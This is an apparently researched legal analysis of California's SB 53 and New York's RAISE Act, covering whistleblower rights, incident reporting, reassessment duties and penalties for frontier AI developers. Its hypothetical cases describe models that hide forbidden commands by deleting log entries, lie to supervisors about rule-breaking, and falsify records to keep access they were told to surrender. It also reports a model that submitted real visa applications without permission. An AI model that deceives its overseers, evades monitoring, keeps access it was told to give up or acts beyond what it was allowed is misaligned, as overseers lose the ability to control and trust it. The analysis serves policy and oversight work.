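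OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The fact that other laboratories identified the same problem may help show that the incidents were hard to prevent, but it does not settle whether OpenAI's own promises misled people. The company's later disclosures are better evidence of good faith since July than of what it believed before then.

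The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. No court has ruled on the claims. A victory under the Unfair Competition Law might not settle how courts should read SB 53, because the judge might not have to decide whether a statement concerned catastrophic risk or whether the good-faith defence applied.

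OpenAI also made a new public commitment in response to the incident. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that on 16 September the company published a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour by its models, which commits it to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". If OpenAI later withheld a serious finding while still advertising that policy, the state could challenge the policy as misleading, even if neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act had required the company to disclose the finding.

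## How can employees bring risk evidence to the state?

In California, staff who work on the risk of serious incidents can take evidence to the attorney general or a federal authority, and their employer may not punish them for it. They need reasonable cause to believe the evidence shows either a danger of catastrophe or a violation of SB 53. Other employees can report violations under an older, more general law. New York's rewritten RAISE Act has no employee protections, so employees there depend on the state's general whistleblower law.

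### Who is a covered employee?

SB 53's employee protections are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of California's Labor Code. They apply to a covered employee, which section 1107 (reproduced by FindLaw) defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The employer can be any frontier developer, large or small.

A researcher who tests models for deception clearly qualifies, as does an engineer who runs the system for monitoring them. A security specialist who guards model weights probably qualifies too, because a theft of weights that leads to an injury is a critical safety incident. A programmer who mostly trains models but reviews safety tests one afternoon a week is a harder case. The definition doesn't require safety to be the employee's main job, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires courts to interpret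 the act liberally, so the programmer has a good argument. His argument would be much weaker if he read the test results only out of curiosity, because he wouldn't have been given responsibility for them.

### What may they disclose, and to whom?

Section 1107.1, also on FindLaw, forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a covered employee for a protected disclosure. It also forbids any policy or contract that prevents one, so a confidentiality agreement can't block it. The employee may give information to:

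- California's attorney general;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee, such as a manager;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

This list omits Cal OES, even though Cal OES receives developers' incident reports. It also omits legislators, journalists, customers and outside researchers. An employee who wants Cal OES to see the evidence would be safer sending it to the attorney general, who may pass it on to other state agencies. Employees' reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act.

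The employee can also call a whistleblower hotline run by the attorney general's office. The office must keep the caller's identity confidential during its initial review, according to *Artificial intelligence models* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

The law protects a disclosure if the employee has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. A developer can release a dangerous model without violating SB 53, and under the first ground its employees could still take evidence of the danger to the attorney general.

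The California working group pointed out that a company might release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 partly fixed this by making large developers' frameworks binding, so a covered employee can now report a breach of the framework as a violation. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so an employee reporting that one ignored its voluntary policy would usually have to show a danger.

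The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed these provisions. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they argued that existing whistleblower law already covered AI safety, and that people could disagree about what counts as a specific and substantial danger. They were right that the phrase is vague, which is also a problem for employees, who must decide whether to speak before any court has interpreted it. But the existing law they preferred mostly protects reports of illegal conduct, so it would not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law.

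### Why the Labor Code has its own definitions

The publication and incident-reporting duties cover frontier models, while the Labor Code uses the broader term "foundation models," which includes models below the computing threshold. Suppose a frontier developer also sells a smaller model, trained with 10^25 operations, and a covered employee finds that it gives expert-level help in making a nerve agent. The developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report on this model or tell the state about incidents involving it, but the employee may still take evidence of the danger to the attorney general.

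If a misaligned model posed a catastrophic risk, staff could disclose the danger even if it was not a frontier model and the developer had no duty to report the incident. Anthropic said the model in its 2026 break-ins, for example, was not a frontier model. The protections apply only if the employer is a frontier developer, so they don't help staff at a company that makes only small models.

The Labor Code also defines a critical safety incident more broadly. For incident reports, a theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, but under the Labor Code, property damage or loss is enough. If criminals used stolen weights to take $3 million from bank accounts and nobody was hurt, the theft of the weights would meet only the Labor Code's definition.

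The Labor Code uses the term "critical safety incident" only to define who is a covered employee. The wider definition therefore covers staff whose job is to prevent financial losses from stolen weights, even if they have no role in preventing deaths or injuries. To disclose the $3 million theft, they would still need reasonable cause to believe that it revealed a danger of catastrophe or a violation of SB 53, because neither protected subject mentions critical safety incidents. Section 1107.2 repeats the rule that a fall in share value isn't property damage.

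### An evaluator who disagrees with her managers

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco releases a model on 1 March 2027, and one of its evaluators keeps testing it. On 3 May she finds that in 12 of 400 sessions the model ran forbidden commands and then deleted them from the activity log the developer uses to monitor it. She tells her managers that day. They accept her results but decide that the behaviour doesn't demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, so they won't report it to Cal OES.

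Their decision doesn't bind her. She may tell the attorney general that the company has failed to report a critical safety incident if she has reasonable cause to believe the behaviour met every part of the definition. The disputed part is a matter of judgement, so she and her managers could reasonably disagree. She would need to explain how the concealment could contribute to a catastrophe. For example, customers might use the model to operate water treatment plants and rely on the same kind of log to notice a dangerous command.

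An employee would probably keep her protection even if a court later decided she was wrong. Horvitz & Levy, a California law firm, describes an appeal about an employee who misunderstood what the state's Equal Pay Act prohibits. The court held that the general whistleblower law protected the employee because the belief in a violation was reasonable, even though it was mistaken. Section 1107.1 uses the same phrase as that law, "reasonable cause to believe", so courts will probably read it the same way.

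The timing of her disclosure could matter because section 1107.1 protects information that the developer "has violated" SB 53, in the past tense. If the company discovered the incident on 3 May, it has until 18 May to report it, so before then it has not yet violated the reporting requirement. She could go to the attorney general sooner if she had reasonable cause to believe that the model already posed a specific and substantial danger. A general worry that deceptive models are unsafe would probably not be specific enough, but the evidence about water treatment plants might be.

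She might have an easier case on other grounds. If the company promised in its framework to start a new risk assessment within ten days of any evidence of concealment, and had not started one by 14 May, she could report that as a violation without showing that a catastrophe had become more likely. She could also report a claim about catastrophic risk that the company repeated after 3 May, such as a statement to customers that its logs would reveal any attempt to evade control.

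The statute protects her for disclosing "information" but doesn't specify whether she may copy the company's files. A careful disclosure might describe the 12 sessions, give their dates and name the people who hold the transcripts. The attorney general could then subpoena the records, as his office did in its investigation of OpenAI. Section 1107.1 wouldn't protect her if she gave the transcripts to a newspaper.

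The employee doesn't have to complain inside the company before going to the state. In this example she already told her managers, which was itself a protected disclosure if she had the necessary belief at the time.

### The anonymous internal channel

A large frontier developer must also provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can make disclosures anonymously. These disclosures cover the same two subjects, dangers and violations, but the employee needs only a good-faith belief that the information indicates one of them. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation and on what it has done in response. To update an anonymous employee, it needs a two-way messaging system, such as a web portal where the employee logs in with a code.

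At least once a quarter, the developer must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. If the employee has accused one of them of wrongdoing, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to share that material with the accused person, but it doesn't expressly forbid it either, so a company could apparently show a chief executive the complaint against him or her. That would be unwise, because it could make the process look unreasonable and invite a retaliation claim.

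The channel gives directors information that managers might otherwise keep from them, and this could affect the company's liability. If an employee discloses in May that the model deletes its logs, and the directors see the disclosure in June, the company would struggle to argue in July that it believed in good faith that its monitoring was reliable. The disclosure could also start New York's 72-hour reporting period.

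But the developer investigates itself. The law sets no deadline for finishing the investigation and doesn't require the company to fix the problem or to send the state the disclosure or the outcome. The company could tell the evaluator every month for a year that it is still investigating. She could give up on the process at any point and go to the attorney general.

Anonymity may also fail in practice. If only three people have seen the transcripts, a detailed disclosure will probably reveal who wrote it. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. If the company identifies and dismisses an employee whose fear was sincere but unreasonable, section 1107.1 might not protect her. A court could avoid this result by holding that a process that exposes its users to dismissal is not reasonable.

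### What happens if the employer retaliates?

An employee who believes that a developer has retaliated against her can sue. She must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that her protected disclosure was a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

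If the company dismissed the evaluator three weeks after she contacted the attorney general, the timing and an angry message from her manager might be enough for the first step. The company could still win if, for example, it had closed her whole department under a plan approved months before she found the problem. Its case would be weaker if it relied on a poor performance review written after her disclosure.

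A covered employee can ask a court for a temporary order before trial, such as one returning her to her job. The court must issue appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. In deciding whether an order is just, the court must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. The order stays in effect during an appeal, but it doesn't prevent the company from disciplining the employee for unrelated conduct.

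If an employee wins a retaliation lawsuit, the court may order the company to pay her reasonable attorney's fees. Section 1107.1 doesn't list other forms of compensation, but it lets her combine its remedies with those in other state laws. SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million applies to failures such as not reporting an incident, but not to retaliation. The employee's lawsuit is therefore the main financial risk for a company that retaliates against her.

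Developers must give covered employees clear notice of these rights. A developer can keep a notice permanently displayed in every workplace, provided that new staff also receive equivalent notice and remote staff receive it periodically. Or it can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure that everyone acknowledges it. Employees should also learn from either method whether the company considers them covered, at least if it sends the annual notice only to employees it considers covered.

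The public doesn't yet have an official count of disclosures under these provisions. The attorney general's first annual report on them is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

### Engineers outside the safety team

Suppose an engineer who builds the company's payment system finds the same deleted log entries. Section 1107.1 doesn't protect him because he isn't responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. He can still use section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 expressly preserves for employees whom section 1107.1 doesn't cover. Work Lawyers' *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law* calls section 1102.5 the broadest law of its kind in the state. The evaluator can use it too.

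The table compares the two sections, using the text of section 1102.5 on FindLaw and the account of the 90-day presumption in Work Lawyers.

| | Section 1107.1 | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Covered employees of frontier developers | Almost all employees in California |
| Protected subjects | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violation of SB 53 | Violation of any state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation |
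| Recipients outside the company | Attorney general or a federal authority | Any government or law enforcement agency, including Cal OES |
| Trade secrets | No stated exception | Doesn't override an employer's rules on trade secrets |
| Retaliation because the employer thinks the employee may speak | Not mentioned | Prohibited |
| Action against the employee within 90 days | No special presumption | A court presumes retaliation unless the employer rebuts it |
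| Civil penalty for retaliation | None stated | Up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, paid to the employee |

The engineer could therefore report that the company failed to disclose a critical safety incident or violated its framework. He would have much less protection if he believed that the model was dangerous but that the company had obeyed every law. According to a notice from the California Department of Industrial Relations, employees may also report unsafe working conditions, but this concerns the safety of employees, not of customers or the public.

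A developer might also invoke the trade-secret exception, claiming that its monitoring methods and test transcripts are trade secrets and disciplining him for sending them to the state. He would be safer reporting the violation in general terms. Section 1107.1 has no such exception, so the evaluator can describe the technical evidence with less risk.

Work Lawyers lists reinstatement, lost pay and damages for emotional distress among the remedies under section 1102.5. An employee has three years to sue and doesn't have to complain to a government agency first.

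### Contractors and outside testers

Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections in September 2025 to address opponents' concerns. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the protections therefore leave out third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. This is a serious gap because developers use outsiders for some of their most sensitive tests. For example, the METR and Redwood Research staff who went to OpenAI's offices to study the Hugging Face breach were not covered employees of OpenAI.

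If a self-employed tester found the deleted log entries, she could report a critical safety incident to Cal OES as a member of the public. But SB 53 wouldn't stop the developer from cancelling her contract in response, and its ban on restrictive contracts doesn't cover her confidentiality agreement. Section 1102.5 generally excludes independent contractors too. She might still be protected if the developer had misclassified her as a contractor.

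Section 1102.5 gives a tester employed by a separate firm some protection, but mainly against that firm. The section also treats as employers certain "client employers", which use workers supplied by a labour contractor. A temporary worker placed by an agency in the developer's evaluation team might therefore have a claim against the developer, while a consultant whose firm delivered a finished report probably would not.

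### What protection does New York offer?

According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's original bill had a section protecting employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the attorney general. Cooley says the March 2026 amendment removed this section, while MultiState says an earlier amendment did. The New York State Senate's current table of contents for the RAISE Act lists no section on employees.

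The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, did not consider this a great loss. His office told MultiState that New York's Labor Law already covered most, if not all, of the same conduct. Pospis Law's *Proposed Amendments to New York’s Whistleblower Law Pass Senate and Assembly* (2021) described an earlier version of the relevant provision, section 740, as extremely narrow, but the amendments it reported took effect in January 2022. An employee now needs only a reasonable belief that an employer's activity, policy or practice violates a law, rule or regulation to report it to a supervisor or a public body.

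Bores's office has a good case on the right to report, because Section 740 also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law. It covers former employees and individual independent contractors. The payment-system engineer and the self-employed tester could therefore both report a dangerous model in New York with protection, but neither is clearly protected in California.

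New York employees usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem before they go to a public body. Exceptions include cases where the danger is imminent and serious, or where a supervisor already knows about the problem and will not correct it. The evaluator in the example could probably go to the state at once, because her managers knew what she had found and had refused to act.

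But section 740 doesn't require an anonymous channel, monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors. The RAISE Act doesn't create a dedicated route for employees' evidence either. An employee can report a critical safety incident to DIGIT through the public reporting mechanism, and the New York State Senate's text appears to exempt such a report from the state's freedom of information law. The exemption doesn't expressly cover other evidence employees might submit, such as proof that a company ignored its framework.

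MultiState points out that most major AI developers are based in California, where their safety staff can use the stronger internal channel. Staff at these companies' New York offices may not have the same rights. SB 53 doesn't state where an employee must work to be covered, but Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that the state's laws don't apply elsewhere.

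## What must a developer do when new evidence changes the risk of a deployed model?

Neither California nor New York requires a developer to withdraw, restrict or retest a released model solely because new evidence shows that it is more dangerous than the developer thought. The developer may have to file an incident report, and repeating its old safety claims becomes risky. Whether it must reassess the model depends almost entirely on what it wrote in its framework.

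Three invented cases show how the duties work together. Each involves the same large frontier developer, with offices in San Francisco and New York, and assumes that the other two cases did not happen. The developer released a model on 1 February 2027, and its own engineers also use it. In the framework it uses for both states, the developer wrote, "We will reassess a deployed model within 45 days of receiving credible evidence that its catastrophic risk is higher than we published." In the system card, it claimed that the model does not deceive the people overseeing it, that staff can rely on the model's activity records, and that the model's hacking ability is below the framework's danger threshold.

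### Outside researchers find deception

On Monday 5 April 2027, university researchers publish the results of a test they designed to find out whether the model would lie. They built a realistic simulation of a power company's control room, gave the model routine work there, and assigned people to supervise it. In 60 of 500 runs, the model took a forbidden shortcut and told its supervisors that it had followed the rules.

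The developer doesn't have to file an incident report because the definition of an incident covers only deception of the developer, and the model deceived the researchers' supervisors. The definition also excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, and nothing in it limits this exclusion to the developer's own tests. The study is still relevant to catastrophic risk, which includes harm from a model that evades the control of its *user*. The National Law Review advises developers that decide not to report to record why.

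DIGIT and Cal OES may receive an internal-use summary, but only if the developer assesses what the study means for its own engineers' use of the model. If its safety team finishes that assessment by 30 June, the summary is due to DIGIT by 30 July and to Cal OES on the developer's three-month schedule. If the team assesses only the risk to customers such as power companies, neither agency receives anything.

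If the study is credible, the promise in the framework applies and the developer must finish its reassessment by 20 May. But it doesn't have to show the result to anyone outside the company if the result concerns only customers' use of the unchanged model. The developer could conclude on 20 May that the risk to power companies is far higher than it had published, continue selling the model and tell no one, without breaking its promise.

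The developer doesn't have to change its framework or publish a new transparency report in response to the study. If it retrains the model to stop the lying and offers the new version to customers on 14 June, it must publish a report by that day, provided the change is substantial. The February system card can probably stay online as a dated document, but after 5 April the developer would need a good reason to repeat the claim that the model does not deceive its overseers.

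If the developer had never written that it would reassess within 45 days, the study would not create a deadline. The developer could read the study, do nothing and still comply with both acts, as long as it didn't repeat the claim.

### The model falsifies records at work

At 10:00 on Wednesday 9 June 2027, the developer's monitoring system finds 23 false entries in the model's activity records. Engineers had been using the model to maintain the company's servers, outside any test, and had told it to give up its access to the computers that train new models. The model kept the access but recorded in those entries that it had given it up.

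The model deceived its developer to get around a control, so the only element of the incident definition in doubt is whether its conduct demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. It probably did, because evading a developer's control is one of the ways a model can contribute to a catastrophe under the statutes, and a model with access to training computers might be able to tamper with its successors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two states' definitions of catastrophic risk as identical, so the answer should be the same in both.

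A cautious developer would therefore report to DIGIT by 10:00 on Saturday 12 June and to Cal OES by 24 June. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply, because nobody is in imminent danger. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to make sure their procedures can distinguish a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time for New York's deadline. Here the developer would have three days to do so, including a Friday and a Saturday. If managers decided the false entries were only a bug, a covered employee who reasonably disagreed could report the concern to California's attorney general.

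The public would see none of this in June. If officials had reviewed the incident by the start of 2028, it might be included in the anonymised totals due then in California's second annual report and New York's first.

The false entries are also credible evidence that the model's risk is higher than the developer had published, so the promised reassessment is due by 24 July. It would almost certainly cover in-house use, so the developer must send a summary to both states. In New York, the summary's due date depends on the quarter in which the developer finishes the assessment. If it finishes on 30 June, the summary is due to DIGIT by 30 July, but finishing on 24 July moves the due date to 30 October, more than four months after the discovery. DIGIT would have the incident report in the meantime, but the developer doesn't have to explain the cause or the remedy in that report.

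Suppose the developer responds on 1 August by adding a rule to its framework that no model may edit its own activity records. This is a material change, so the developer must publish it with a justification by 31 August. The justification could be the first public sign of a problem, though the developer might redact details to protect its cybersecurity. The developer doesn't have to publish a new transparency report, because the model hasn't changed.

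Customers are worse off here than in the case of the university study, which they could read for themselves. They may be relying on the same kind of activity records, and only the developer knows that the model can falsify them. If the developer repeated the system card's claim about those records after 9 June, it would be very hard to argue that it acted in good faith. Saying nothing is safer for the developer under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, although consumer-protection law may treat that as concealment.

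If the same 23 entries had appeared in a test of whether the model would falsify its records, the developer wouldn't have to file an incident report in either state. It would still have to reassess the model and send the summaries, because neither duty has an exemption for tests.

Whether an episode counts as a critical safety incident can depend on whether the model deceived its developer. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Hoefer's account does not suggest that the model hid its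 actions from Anthropic, so the episode would probably not be a critical safety incident, even though the model acted on a live government system without permission.

### A better test reveals an old danger

On Monday 13 September 2027, the developer's testers repeat the hacking tests with better software tools and more attempts at each task. The model solves 68% of the tasks, up from 34% before its release. The framework sets the danger threshold at 50%. The model has not changed since February, so it was already above the threshold when customers first got access.

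Discovering a new capability in a deployed model is not by itself a critical safety incident in either state. If the model has not harmed or deceived anyone, the developer can know that it is selling a model above its own danger threshold without having to file an incident report.

The new result starts the 45-day period, so the reassessment is due by 28 October 2027. If the reassessment covers in-house use and the developer finishes it in October, the summary is due to DIGIT by 30 January 2028, four and a half months after the test. Cal OES would receive its copy on the developer's schedule.

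The developer may also want to add the better test to its framework. If it does so on 20 September and the change is material, it must publish the new text and its reasons by 20 October. If it raised the threshold from 50% to 75% that day, which would put the model below the threshold again, it would have to publish the new threshold and its reasons by the same deadline, but no official could reject the change.

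No new transparency report is due, even if the developer decides to offer the model only to customers whose identity it has checked. That restriction would make the February report out of date, because a transparency report must list any general restrictions on a model's use, but neither act requires the developer to update the report for that reason.

The claim in the system card was wrong when the developer published it. The error doesn't make the claim unlawful if the original tests were reasonable, but of the three cases, this is the easiest one in which to argue for a duty to correct like the one in securities law. The developer can't repeat the claim after 13 September.

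This case depends mostly on how the developer worded its commitment about the threshold. If it wrote, "Before release, we will add identity checks to any model that our tests place above the threshold," it kept its promise, because its January tests placed the model below. If it wrote, "We will not offer a model above the threshold without identity checks," it is breaking its framework every day that it sells the model without them, and arguably has been since February. The good-faith defence wouldn't help, because it protects statements, not failures to comply. The developer would have to add the checks or stop offering the model, and neither act gives it a grace period.

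### The duties compared

The table assumes the original facts of each case, with the reassessment finished on its last permitted day.

| Duty | Outside study, 5 April | False records, 9 June | Crossed threshold, 13 September | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | No. The model deceived others, in a test designed to elicit deception | Probably. DIGIT by 12 June, Cal OES by 24 June; the public sees only annual totals | No. A capability is not an incident | The statutes |
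| Internal-use summary | Only if the developer assesses its own use. DIGIT by 30 July; Cal OES on the developer's schedule | Yes, once it has assessed its own use. DIGIT by 30 October; Cal OES on the developer's schedule | Only if the developer assesses its own use. DIGIT by 30 January 2028; Cal OES on the developer's schedule | The statutes require the summary; the framework or the developer's choice produces the assessment |
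| Promised assessment | Yes, by 20 May. No outsider has to see it | Yes, by 24 July. The states see a summary of the in-house part | Yes, by 28 October. The states see a summary of any in-house part | The framework |
| Framework modification | No | Only because the developer chooses to add a rule. Public by 31 August | Only if the developer chooses a material change. Public by 20 October | The developer chooses; the statutes set the 30 days |
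| New transparency report | No, unless it deploys a substantially modified version. Public by that day | Same | Same | The statutes, with the developer's own test of "substantially modified" |
| Correction of public statements | No express duty, but repeating the claim is risky from 5 April | Same, from 9 June | Same, from 13 September; the strongest argument for a duty to correct | The statutes and consumer-protection law |

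Another developer with the same evidence would reach the same conclusion about incident reports, because the definition of an incident doesn't depend on a developer's framework. But that developer might not have to reassess its model. The university study triggers a fixed deadline here only because this developer's framework includes a sentence it could have left out.

### No duty to withdraw, retest or republish

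The rewritten New York act contains only one bar on deploying a model. Under section 1428 in the New York State Senate's text, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed its disclosure statement and paid its share of DIGIT's costs. The statement covers ownership and contact details, not the model's risk, so a developer that had filed and paid could continue selling the model in all three cases. California's act has no such bar.

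The original RAISE Act restricted the release of unreasonably risky models. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the version signed in December 2025 required developers to test models before deployment for an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The test came before deployment, so it is uncertain whether a developer would have had to withdraw a model that failed a better test seven months later.

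The old version would have changed other answers too. According to Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, it defined a safety incident as an event that gives "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including harm from a model's autonomous behaviour or a failure of safeguards. The false records would very likely have met that definition, and the developer would not have had to decide whether the model had deceived it. An early New York State Senate text of the bill required developers to write their safety protocols specifically enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. A rule like that might have prevented the dispute over what the developer promised about its hacking threshold.

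Neither current act sets a schedule for retesting released models. The yearly review covers the framework, and the three-month interval covers the summaries sent to the state. In their findings, New York's legislators described incident reporting as a way to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI. They also wrote that safety depends partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks. But these are statements of purpose, and a prosecutor could not sue a company for failing to follow them.

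A developer also does not have to publish a new safety case when the old one fails. Once the false records were discovered, the developer's argument that monitoring keeps the model safe would have lost its main support, but it could wait until its next model release to publish a replacement. Some companies do more than the law requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has sections on the timing and outside review of its Risk Reports. According to its introduction, the first of those reports evaluates the catastrophic risk from the company's AI systems in light of their capabilities and safeguards, so it covers more than a single new model. But Anthropic (2026) calls the policy voluntary.

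DIGIT could probably require a corrected safety argument by regulation. But its power to add requirements covers reporting and publication, so an order to withdraw a model would almost certainly need a new law. Governor Hochul said in September 2026 that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

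Other laws may still give a developer reason to act. Section 1424 of the New York act preserves duties and remedies under existing law, so a person injured by the model could try to sue for negligence and use the developer's test results as evidence.

### Should developers make these decisions?

The developer usually knows most about what a finding means. A model that gives deceptive answers in a simulated control room may be dangerous in a power station but harmless in a translation service, so the developer could block the first use without withdrawing the model from everyone. Withdrawal can also cause problems for users, such as a hospital that had built its records system around the model and would have to switch quickly to another, perhaps with flaws nobody had yet looked for. In discussing this dilemma, the California Assembly quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that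 measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary".

A duty to withdraw could also discourage testing. The developer learned that its model had crossed the threshold because it had improved its own tests. If it had been automatically required to withdraw the model after a bad result, its managers would have had a strong reason to keep using the old tests.

Developers may also break strict promises that become too hard to keep. When Anthropic loosened its voluntary policy in February 2026, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argued that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow. Developers do lose some freedom under the current system. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it pointed out that companies would face monetary penalties for breaking the commitments in their frameworks.

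The first argument against this is that the developer earns money every day the model stays on sale, while customers and strangers bear much of the risk. The developer can also rewrite its commitments once they become inconvenient. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic's revision broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. If the developer in the threshold case raised its limit from 50% to 75%, people who had chosen the model because of the 50% limit would be in the same position.

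Outsiders can't fully make up for this. In November 2026, New York launched a programme to test AI systems independently, with Governor Hochul saying that the stakes were too high to "simply take AI companies at their word" (Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* (2026)). Researchers at the new centre will examine whether systems can be manipulated or produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). They might well produce a study like the one in the first case, but they would be unlikely to discover the false records, because Engadget notes that the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly. Even if they found a serious problem, the developer would not have to respond unless it had promised to in its framework.

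These arguments are much better reasons to let the developer decide whether to withdraw a model than to let it decide whether to reassess one. Deciding what to do about a dangerous model takes technical judgement, and an official with a two-sentence incident report would often get it wrong. If the developer had to reassess the model after credible new evidence and publish whether it will keep, restrict or withdraw it, the company would still make that judgement. This would add some work, and developers and officials would argue over which evidence was credible. But the developer in these cases had already accepted most of that burden when it promised to reassess within 45 days.

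## Who checks compliance, and what are the penalties?

In both states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Neither act provides for routine inspections, so a breach may stay hidden until an employee, a researcher or the company reveals it.

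### California's attorney general

Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) reproduces California's penalty section. A large frontier developer can face a penalty if it:

- fails to publish or send a document that meets the act's requirements;
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

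The amount of the penalty depends on how severe the violation is. A district attorney or a customer who found a breach could not sue for the penalty and would have to take the evidence to the attorney general.

Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties as large ones, but SB 53 sets no penalty for violating them. For example, a company with $300 million in revenue that hid a death caused by its frontier model would violate SB 53 but face no fine under it. The attorney general could try to treat the failure as an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law, where the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. A court could also order the company to change its practices.

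The list has gaps for large developers too, since it doesn't cover skipping the annual review of the framework or failing to keep unredacted text for five years. Cities and counties can't fill these gaps because the California Legislature barred them from enforcing any rule adopted since 1 January 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, for example, could not order its own audits.

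### What Cal OES can do with a report

Cal OES must review developers' incident reports and may send them to other state agencies, presumably including the attorney general's office. Before sharing a report, it must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It doesn't have to tell the attorney general when a report suggests a violation. It can't fine a developer, and SB 53 gives it no power to demand documents.

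For example, a developer might submit a report on 10 May about an incident it discovered on 1 March. The report would be almost two months late, and Cal OES staff would be the first officials able to notice. They could forward it to the attorney general or file it without further action.

A missing internal-use summary is harder to act on. The confidentiality rules protect the summaries themselves, so they probably don't stop Cal OES from telling the attorney general that a company hasn't sent one. But the attorney general would have to find out whether the company had made any assessment to summarise.

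From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must report annually on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for disclosures from employees. Both reports go to the legislature and the governor, and both must be anonymised and aggregated. They may contain little detail, because so few companies train frontier models that even a short description of one incident could identify the developer. Neither office has to count suspected violations, investigations or penalties, so legislators could read both reports without learning whether companies obey SB 53.

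At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to Mission Local. Anyone can check that a developer has published a framework and a system card, but only people with inside information can tell whether the company does what the framework promises.

California's main public case against a frontier developer, Attorney General Rob Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI, relies on older laws. A few other states have sued or are considering lawsuits over AI agents that broke into outside websites, generally under existing consumer-protection law, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

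### New York's registration system

DIGIT, the New York office that implements the RAISE Act, has more regulatory powers than Cal OES. It can make rules to carry out the act and add reporting or publication requirements. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adopt regulations changing which developers the law covered. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed that power in September 2025 and left the Department of Technology to make recommendations instead.

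DIGIT is a new office. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul appointed Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act. Specialists in cybersecurity and technology regulation elsewhere in the Department of Financial Services were already working on the law, and WRFA reported that more full-time staff would follow.

Large frontier developers that operate in New York must register through the state's online portal, which opened in November, by 1 January 2027. They do this by filing a disclosure statement. Morrison Foerster lists what it must contain:

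- the developer's name and any other names it does business under;
- the addresses of its main office and its offices in New York State;
- its major owners;
- three points of contact.

A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%, so a company with widely held shares may have nobody to list. The statement would help an official reach the right person during an emergency.

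Registered developers also share the cost of running the programme, and this fee could matter more to a company's budget than a fine. As a hypothetical example, if the programme cost $12 million a year and six developers split that equally, each would pay $2 million, twice the maximum penalty for a first violation.

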